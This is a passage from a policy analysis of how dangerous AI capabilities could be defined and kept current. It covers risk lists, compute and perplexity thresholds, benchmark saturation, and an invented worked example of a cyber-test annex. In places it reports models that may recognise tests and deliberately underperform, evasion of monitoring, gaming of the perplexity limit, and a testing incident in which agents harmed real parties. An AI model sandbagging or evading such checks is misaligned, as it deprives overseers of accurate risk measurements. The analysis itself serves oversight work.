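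The report gives officials a common vocabulary, and Schuett and colleagues drew on the first edition for their definition of advanced AI. But its terms do not always match those in law. It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and the last category covers effects on society such as lost jobs and weakened human autonomy. Under the EU's AI Act, systemic risk comes from the most capable models and includes help with biological weapons, which the report puts under malicious use. A minister who read both could easily think the term meant the same thing in each.

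The second effort is joint testing. At Seoul, ten countries and the EU signed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024), which led to a network of national AI institutes that November. The network had run three joint testing exercises by July 2025. In the first, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1. The third tested AI agents, including on hacking tasks, and examined how settings such as the number of attempts affected the results.

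The network's testing exercises resemble the 1946 trial of the ICD's sixth revision, in which three countries tested the new list on their own records before anyone adopted it. A threshold such as "completes a simulated attack" is of little use until institutes in two countries can test the same model and get the same answer. The institutes did not decide in these exercises what result should count as dangerous, and China is not a member of the network.

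### Do rival powers agree on the gravest risks?

Some observers think agreement is closer than the missed deadline suggests. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy (GCSP), argues that policymakers in very different political systems are coming to identify the same four dangers: cyberattacks on critical systems, help with biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that their operators cannot control.

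In a report, the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank that wants a global compact on these risks, proposes that governments treat models as frontier models if they were trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 operations and their abilities go well beyond the previous best. Governments would review the figure as algorithms improve. South Korea's rules already use roughly 10^26 as a reference point, and a draft bill in the US Congress aims for a similar figure.

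China has published frameworks too. TC260, the committee that writes its cybersecurity standards, has one with a separate tier for advanced systems near the same figure, according to the article. Another, by the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the safety consultancy Concordia AI, calls for tests of a model's most dangerous abilities before release. It separates "yellow lines", which give early warning, from "red lines" that a model must not cross. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind tell developers to test for many of the same things, so the laboratory's framework is perhaps the best evidence that scientists in rival countries worry about similar dangers. Neither Chinese framework is binding.

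The evidence for agreement on all four dangers is weaker. The table compares the article's list with three texts by governments or their advisers.

| Danger | Seoul ministers, 2024 | EU code of practice, 2025 | California's SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Large-scale manipulation | Only as a way to evade oversight | Yes | No |

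The article says nobody disputes the four risks, but California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out manipulation. The article also calls loss of control the most debated of the four, although all three texts include it.

The proposed compute band has a similar problem. The EU's threshold is one tenth of the band's lower limit. The American government has dropped its export threshold of 10^26 and keeps its current test for covered models secret.

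The article also proposes a common definition of an AI safety incident, which is probably easier to agree on. It would cover events such as the theft of model weights, an autonomous cyberattack that causes harm, or a significant loss of control, and companies would report them within about 72 hours. Officials could apply the definition to events that have already happened, as they apply the ICD to deaths, without predicting what a model might do.

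Washington and Beijing have described their direct talks on AI in different words. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to ‘super intelligence’ dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After the two leaders discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026).

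Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, described a more specific agreement, under which humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The written statements released after the talks did not include this.

The two accounts are compatible, but they could require different things. Suppose a drone chooses its own targets and fires without asking, while an officer watches and can switch it off. A government could call that human control because the officer can stop the drone, but it would be harder to say that a human was involved in each decision to fire. In November 2024, by contrast, the US and Chinese governments both published accounts of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that included the same narrow statement that humans should control any decision to use nuclear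 weapons.

The next text could be harder to write because the United States and China use different names for AI. American officials now call AI systems "super intelligence", while China's account of the November talks used the ordinary term. If a draft promised limits on super intelligence, the Americans could mean any AI system and the Chinese could mean only machines that surpass people.

### The White House accord

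On 29 September 2026, US President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The same day, he ordered federal agencies to use the new name, without changing the legal definition of AI. The accord contained promises but no dates, according to Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

The president's AI task force began work in October and told the companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December its leaders and the companies agreed on the first deadlines. By 31 December each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an outside auditor. The companies must also publish a plan by then for technical controls in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity, according to the Chinese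 financial news report *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师* (中财网, 2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for reviews by their boards (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

These deadlines are in an awkward order because the companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due. Until the standards are ready, auditors can only check each company against its own policy, and those policies differ. They could still report whether a company had followed its own rules, which outsiders have had little independent evidence about.

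The accord also sets no limit on model capabilities, because it is about how companies manage risk, and it has no penalties. A semiconductor company and a chatbot developer signed the same text, which suggests that the common standards will have to be fairly general. Microsoft and Amazon, which have published their own safety policies, are not among the six.

Even so, the companies have accepted dates, which make it easier to see when they fall short. In Seoul, governments set themselves a deadline for proposals and let it pass with little public notice. If one of the six companies has no auditor in January, reporters can ask why.

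### A limit measured by perplexity

OpenAI has suggested measuring AI progress with a single number, perplexity. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. He published the company's scores alongside the proposal, although they would show competitors where OpenAI stood.

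Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains. Developers calculate it for a model that has finished pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns from a vast amount of text. They show the model a passage one token at a time and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next:

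perplexity = 1 ÷ (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Suppose a model gives the right tokens in a three-token passage probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as guessing at random among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 would have a perplexity of about 2.5. Researchers often report the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, called the loss, which always ranks models in the same order.

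On 30 November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They wanted to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, with developers able to relax the limits as safety methods improve. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. They argued that developers need shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. OpenAI had paused some of its work in September at what they called "a real competitive cost".

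Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal did not include a first limit, name anyone to check compliance, or set a penalty. In *People must remain in control of the future*, the education researcher Stephen Downes (2026) more harshly called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too dismissive, since Pachocki had published real measurements that others could use. But Downes had reason to distrust limits that can change when nobody has said who may change them. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can also change their lists, but under a procedure that specifies who decides and how long it takes.

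Altman and Brockman want a limit relative to people, but perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A fall in perplexity from 4 to 3.5 shows that a model has improved, but not how far it is ahead of an engineer or a virologist.

### Objections to the measure

*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledged. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between companies, give little information about particular dangers, and don't reflect progress after pretraining. Nobody knows how low perplexity can go.

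The first difficulty arises partly because companies split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give a sentence a probability of 1 in 256. If one model splits the sentence into four tokens, its perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into two, its perplexity is 16, although both predicted the sentence equally well. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily compile one set of texts for testing every company. The tester would also have to average over a unit that all the models share, such as characters, instead of tokens.

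A company could also make its model's perplexity score worse on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every word containing Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that, but they might miss a subtler change. If a company made its model 1,000 times less confident about one token in every hundred, a perplexity of 4 would rise to about 4.3. That might be enough to avoid crossing a limit, and the model would lose very little useful ability. Auditors would therefore need to examine the company's training methods and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to test what it can do.

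Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the proposal and published Anthropic's own loss curve in return. He called loss an excellent research tool but thought it had three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

His main objection was that loss does not account for reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. He compared four OpenAI models using Anthropic's scores for their overall ability. The figures come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his article.

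| Models compared | Pretraining loss | Overall ability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Larsen and colleagues have a similar worry about future AI, because they think it plausible that companies could turn today's pretrained models into an AI that outperforms human AI researchers through later training alone.

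Kaplan also argued that companies could easily worsen their loss by changing how they train, without making their models weaker. His last objection was that if developers limited only pretraining, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of practice environments for this stage, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

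Larsen and colleagues raised another problem, which would affect most ways of slowing AI down. While the limit was in force, companies would keep discovering better methods without using them in their largest models. AI capabilities could then jump if a rival stole those methods, or if a company applied them all at once when the limit loosened. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to restrict research into better pretraining methods as well.

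They still supported the limit in its simple form. They expected people to notice the worst attempts to game it and to improve the standard over time, much as WHO's committees amend the ICD. They made it a condition that a reasonable third party should judge compliance.

Kaplan wants developers to track three other things alongside loss: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear but harder to measure, because testers have to work with finished models, which may recognise a test and deliberately underperform. There is little reason to worry about this with a pretrained model that only predicts text, so auditors measuring perplexity would mainly have to watch the company.

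## What the cases share, where they differ, and how an AI definition could be kept current

The table compares six definitions that somebody has had to draft, defend and revise.

| Definition | Who drafts | Who can block a change | Legal force | What follows from being in the category | How it changes | Time between major changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD | WHO staff and expert committees | The World Health Assembly, for revisions | Binds members that don't opt out; no penalty | Someone counts the case | Revisions and yearly releases | 8 to 29 years |
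| ISIC | A task team under UNCEISC | The UN Statistical Commission | Recommendation | Statisticians count the firm | Revisions | 10 to 21 years |
| Chemical weapons schedules | Member states | More than a third of those voting at the Conference | Binds every member | The holder must declare the chemical and admit inspectors | Council recommendation, then a vote if anyone objects | 22 years before the first change to Schedule 1 |
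| Control on intrusion software | Working groups of governments | Any one member | Voluntary until national law copies it | The exporter needs a licence | Yearly meeting, by consensus | 4 years |
| EU list of high-risk uses | The European Commission | The Parliament or the Council | Binding law | The provider takes on extra duties | The Commission edits the list; new headings need a new law | 2 years |
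| Company capability thresholds | The company | Nobody outside it | Voluntary, though California can penalise a large developer for breaking its own policy | The company adds safeguards | The company rewrites its policy | Months, in Anthropic's case |

### Features that recur

Small groups wrote almost all of these definitions. Three countries drafted the sixth revision of the ICD, one task team drafted the latest ISIC, and three governments proposed the broad entries for Novichoks. Larger bodies then mostly accepted or rejected a finished text, but they still influenced it because the drafters had to work out what would pass, as Bertillon did by writing to hundreds of people.

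Drafters did better when they first tried a definition on real cases. Three countries used the 1946 trial to correct the new ICD before anyone adopted it, and American officials learned from trial questions that they could not reliably identify manufacturers without factories. The governments behind the 2013 control on intrusion software seem to have learned only afterwards how much defensive work it covered.

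The statistical schemes also have several levels of detail. Bertillon's three lists and ISIC's four levels let small offices use broad categories while larger offices use finer ones. Similarly, a country without a testing institute could join an AI agreement by adopting a general description of a dangerous capability and relying on other countries' test results.

The broad parts of a definition usually last longer than the lists beneath them. The general definition of a chemical weapon has not changed since 1997, although members have added chemicals to the schedules. Changing the EU's eight headings for high-risk AI uses requires a new law, but changing the uses listed under them does not. The broad parts last because they leave a lot open, so people still need the lists to decide particular cases.

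Enforcement is weak in all the international schemes, but countries adopted the ICD and ISIC because they wanted figures they could compare with their neighbours'. A company that must delay a product because of a shared definition gains much less from accepting it.

### Counting and restricting

Gaps do more harm in definitions used to restrict people than in those used to count them. A patient whose disease has no ICD code is recorded in a residual category and still counted in the total. A nerve agent missing from the chemical schedules is still banned as a weapon, but a maker that hides its purpose avoids the routine declarations and inspections required for scheduled chemicals.

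Categories used for counting also attract less pressure, at least until someone attaches money or blame to them. Game companies fought a diagnosis, and American manufacturers fought a reclassification that would have changed no firm's duties. But most of the people and firms that statisticians classify have little reason to disguise themselves, unlike a spyware company or a government with a secret weapons programme.

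The cases also differ in whether the effects of delay can be repaired. A statistical office that adopts a new edition ten years late can use dual coding to repair the break in its figures, but inspectors cannot visit a laboratory that its owners demolished before the rules took effect.

Some AI definitions only classify things, while others set restrictions. The definition in the national accounts classifies investment, and countries accepted it without a vote. Capability thresholds set restrictions, and companies have repeatedly reworded theirs as their models approached them. A shared definition of an AI incident would fall in between, because officials would use it only to count incidents, but a company might prefer not to report one.

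The drafting of AI definitions resembles the older cases fairly closely. A small circle of people worked on the American state laws and the EU's code of practice, and the joint tests by national AI institutes are a kind of field trial. The comparison is weaker in three areas.

### Developers can shape the tests and the terms

AI companies write most of the thresholds and run most of the tests, and small choices in setting up a test can change the score a great deal. Anterola and colleagues cite CyberGym, a set of 1,507 tasks built on real software flaws. The best published score on the full set was about 20 per cent, while OpenAI reported 81.8 per cent for GPT-5.5 on a subset, using its own testing software. Some of that gap comes from GPT-5.5 being a newer model, but outsiders can't tell how much. If a law named CyberGym and a pass mark of 50 per cent without fixing the tasks and the software,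 a developer could choose the version that gave the result it wanted.

Developers can also train towards a test, and keeping the questions secret may not be enough protection. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 language benchmarks and found that those with private questions plateaued about as often as public ones. Only four of the 60 were private, so the finding is tentative.

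However, interested parties have long shaped definitions. Russia wrote some of the chemical entries that now bind it, and companies propose codes for the American version of the ICD. Excluding developers would also remove the people who know most about the models, and the intrusion software control suggests that problems can arise when drafters don't fully understand the work they regulate.

Outsiders can also do the testing. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that it tested two OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

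The objection therefore applies more strongly to tests than to defined terms. A developer can lower a model's score while keeping nearly all of its ability, as critics of the perplexity proposal showed. Developers could reasonably help draft an AI definition, as long as someone else scores the models.

After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that an organisation should not sell services to developers and later audit them.

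### Few states and firms hold the evidence

Only a developer and the few institutes it trusts can test an unreleased model without its filters. Developers also hold most of the records that show whether safeguards work, so most governments would have to vote on an AI threshold without being able to check the results it is based on.

The firms that hold this evidence may not want to share it. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought a company might hide a risk if disclosing it could lead to a lawsuit. They suggested legal protection for companies that report in good faith, and sharing general findings with the public but details only with trusted technical bodies. They also wanted a neutral body to collect reports, as NASA does for aviation because airlines hesitated to share data with their regulator.

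In earlier cases, though, a few countries also held much of the evidence. Three countries tested the 1948 ICD mainly on their own patients, and dozens of others adopted it. Western governments knew about the Novichoks for decades before the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules covered them.

Evidence about AI may even spread faster. Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it, and AISI found that such models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks in 2025. It later found a narrower gap, but cautioned that open models might not match the next jump as quickly. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap at 6 to 7 months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

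Within a year or so, a government could use an open model to check whether a test measures what its designers intended. It still couldn't check a new closed model before release, which is when the threshold has to work. The shortage of evidence is therefore a bigger obstacle to applying a definition than to agreeing on one.

### The thing defined changes within months

FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's set of extremely hard mathematics problems, lasted 14 months. The best model scored about 5 per cent at its launch in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to the Chinese outlet QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). At that pace, 14 such tests would have become saturated, one after another, in the 17 years between the last two editions of ISIC.

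Tier 4 was not badly designed. The best models initially scored between 0.1 and 10 per cent on it, the range that *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends for a new benchmark.

Cyber tests have become too easy just as quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, the simulated company network on which Anterola and colleagues based their proposed floor. AISI then built harder networks. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in, but by 1 December two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

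An amendment to the chemical schedules takes about a year even if nobody objects. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could do alone was doubling every 4.7 months (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). At that rate, the tasks models could do alone would become almost six times as long during one amendment. AISI does not present the trend as a forecast, but its previous estimate was a doubling every 8 months, and the next two models it reported on exceeded both trends.

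One good reply to this argument is that a definition can remain valid after the test for it becomes outdated. For example, "can break into a protected network without expert help" describes the same ability now as it did in 2024.

Thresholds also need less from a test than rankings do. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when nobody can reliably tell the best models apart and their scores are close to the highest that models reach. A threshold only has to show which side of the line a model is on, so a saturated benchmark can still be used for one, even if every model passes.

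But if every new model is above the line, the line no longer helps regulators decide which ones need the most attention. They then have to either apply the duties to all of them or draw a higher line. That choice depends on how much risk people will accept, so a better test can't settle it.

Benchmark lifetimes also vary a good deal. Of the 60 benchmarks that Akhtar and colleagues studied, 29 were highly saturated, including about 43 per cent of those less than two years old. Benchmarks with more questions tended to last longer, and several expert-written ones still separated the best models after years of use.

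Rapid change is thus a problem mainly for the tests, and their maintainers need a procedure for updating them in response to events. Most workshop participants thought a risk model should be updated when a much more capable model or a new kind of attack appears, not only on a schedule. WHO's response to COVID-19 showed that a body can act within a day if it has prepared a slot in advance.

### Who could maintain the thresholds

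No one is yet responsible for keeping a shared AI definition current, though researchers have suggested several kinds of body that could do it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (January 2026) found that no one had published a single authoritative set of thresholds since the Seoul summit.

A standards body could keep the definition current. Workshop participants mentioned Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies product safety, and bodies like NIST, the US standards agency. Such organisations know how to write tests that different laboratories can repeat, and companies already follow their standards. But *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper about releasing model weights, describes formal processes such as ISO certification as slow compared with AI development. The European standards for high-risk systems were late, which supports that criticism. Industry experts also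 write many of the standards.

One option is a network of national institutes, which *Beyond the Binary* prefers because the institutes can develop both thresholds and ways of testing for them. *AI risk thresholds*, a proposal by the think tank Centre for Future Generations for the 2025 Paris summit, called for countries to adopt interim thresholds at once and revise them regularly. It suggested that the network could grow into a formal body for this work.

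The institutes already test models together, and in May 2026 AISI announced an agreement with its Australian counterpart to work on good testing practice. But China is not in the network, the members' priorities differ, and developers decide how much access the institutes get. An institute that helps a company before a release and later judges the same model would also have the conflict of interest that Jackson and colleagues warn about.

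**A treaty annex.** CFG points out that other dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power, define acceptable risk internationally, and that countries then adopt the limits through national rules or treaties. An AI treaty could put its thresholds in an annex, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does with its schedules. The annex would bind every member, and a two-thirds majority could overrule an objecting government. However, governments would first have to agree on a treaty, and the powers with the leading laboratories would have to accept that others could outvote them. The United States would also have to publish the kind of threshold it now keeps secret. Even then, an amendment procedure like the Convention's would be too slow to keep tests current.

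Some workshop participants wanted an AI equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a scientific panel that compares the results of many independent research groups. Such a panel could tell governments when the evidence had changed, and it would not depend on one group's method. Jackson and colleagues note that the IPCC works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates of risk. An AI panel would face this pressure from developers as well as governments.

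The workshop also identified a trade-off that affects all four options. A process with many participants has more legitimacy, but agreement is harder to reach and interested parties have more chances to apply pressure. A small expert body can act faster but may struggle to win trust.

The old classifications dealt with this by dividing the work. The World Health Assembly adopts each edition of the ICD, and WHO's committees make the yearly changes. For AI, governments could agree on the general description and the duties that follow from it, and leave the tests to the institutes, the only candidates that already run such tests. A scientific panel could check the institutes' choices.

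### A worked example

The following definition, its rules and all its scores are invented.

A group of governments could agree on a general clause under which a model has a dangerous cyber capability if it can break into an ordinary organisation's network and steal protected data without expert help. Developers of such models would have to tighten security and limit access. Only the governments could change the clause.

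An annex names the test, which is similar to The Last Ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a nine-stage attack that ends with the theft of data from an internal database. National institutes, not developers, give each model 20 attempts with 100 million tokens each and the same testing software. A model passes if it completes the whole attack at least four times.

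The pass mark limits the effect of luck but doesn't remove it. A model with a 5 per cent chance of success on each attempt would reach four successes in only about one in 60 tests, but a model with a 20 per cent chance would still fall short about 41 per cent of the time. Real results also vary in this way. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, and AISI reported 3 of 10.

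The annex also sets out when the test must be replaced. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that designers set the rules for retiring a benchmark when they create it. Here, the institutes must replace the test once five models from at least three developers each complete 18 or more of the 20 attempts, or once the institutes find that the solution has leaked. They keep a harder test in reserve, and within 60 days of either event they must run at least eight models on both tests and publish the scores. The new test then takes effect unless two-thirds of the governments vote against it within 30 days, so no single government can block it.

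Two years later, five models reach 18 complete attacks in 20 attempts, and the institutes carry out the dual coding. The table gives the counts.

| Model (invented) | Old test | New test | In the category under the old test? | In the category under the new test, with the same pass mark? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | No | No |
| B | 2 | 0 | No | No |
| C | 5 | 1 | Yes | No |
| D | 18 | 3 | Yes | No |
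| E | 18 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| F | 19 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| G | 20 | 13 | Yes | Yes |
| H | 20 | 17 | Yes | Yes |

If the institutes kept the pass mark at four, models C and D would leave the category although neither had changed. Removing them would be right if ordinary networks had become as hard to attack as the new test. If they hadn't, D could still break into most of them. The institutes could lower the mark to three to keep D, or to one to keep both, but a model that averages one success in 20 attempts would score zero more than a third of the time. They could also require the developers of C and D to keep their safeguards until somebody showed that ordinary networks had become harder to attack.

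The published correspondence would show that a score of 18 on the old test matches one between 3 and 6 on the new test, and that four of every six models the old test put in the category stay there under the new one. Suppose regulators counted 30 dangerous models in the last year of the old test and 22 in the first year of the new one. Converting the old count gives 30 × 4 ÷ 6 = 20, so the number rose by 10 per cent, although the unconverted counts show a fall of 27 per cent.

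The dual coding would be cheap, at most $160,000 at an assumed price of $5 per million tokens. Running eight models on two tests, with 20 attempts at each, would take 320 runs and at most 32 billion tokens. However, the institutes would depend on developers to provide models already withdrawn from sale.

### Where the scheme could fail

Eight models are too few for a reliable conversion. If D had completed one more attack on the new test, the ratio would be five in six, the converted count would be 25, and the same figures would show a fall of 12 per cent. Few developers make models this capable, so the institutes could not easily enlarge the sample.

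The reserve test might also become too easy before anyone needed it. AISI's results on Zero Energy suggest how suddenly this can happen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every run it completed. If all eight invented models had scored either 0 or 20 on the new test, every possible pass mark would have divided them in the same way, so the scores could not have helped the institutes choose one. The institutes would need several reserve tests of different difficulty and would have to keep making harder ones.

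Companies would see the dual-coded scores before the institutes set the new pass mark. The developer of D would gain from a mark of four and could find technical reasons to prefer it. The governments could prevent this by writing the rule for choosing the mark into the annex beforehand. For example, the rule could require the new test to keep in the category every model that completed at least half of its attempts on the old one, which would keep D and remove C.

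Testing can go wrong. In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on an existing simulated network and a new one, and in ten of the 122 runs an agent acted against real people and organisations outside the test (AISI, *Incident Report*). AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests and could resume most of its work only around 1 October (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). A 60-day deadline would have run out during that pause, so the scheme needs more than one institute that can run the tests.

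The annex would also have to define what counts as a new model. Mythos Preview's two different scores on The Last Ones came from two versions of the model, according to AISI, and only the later version completed a second network that no earlier model had completed. If the institutes tested only new products, a model could enter the category through an update without anyone noticing, but testing every update would probably take nearly all of their time.

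Finally, the test covers only one dangerous capability, completing an attack. Anterola and colleagues describe TitanCA, a system of cooperating AI agents that found 203 confirmed flaws in open-source software, all unknown to the software's maintainers. A criminal with enough skill could use such flaws, but a system that only finds them would score zero on this test because it never completes an attack. The general clause would not cover it either, because the criminal supplies the expert help. Anterola and colleagues would track the discovery of flaws separately from complete attacks, with a test for each. The governments could do the same by widening the clause and adding a second test to the annex, which the institutes would also have to keep current.
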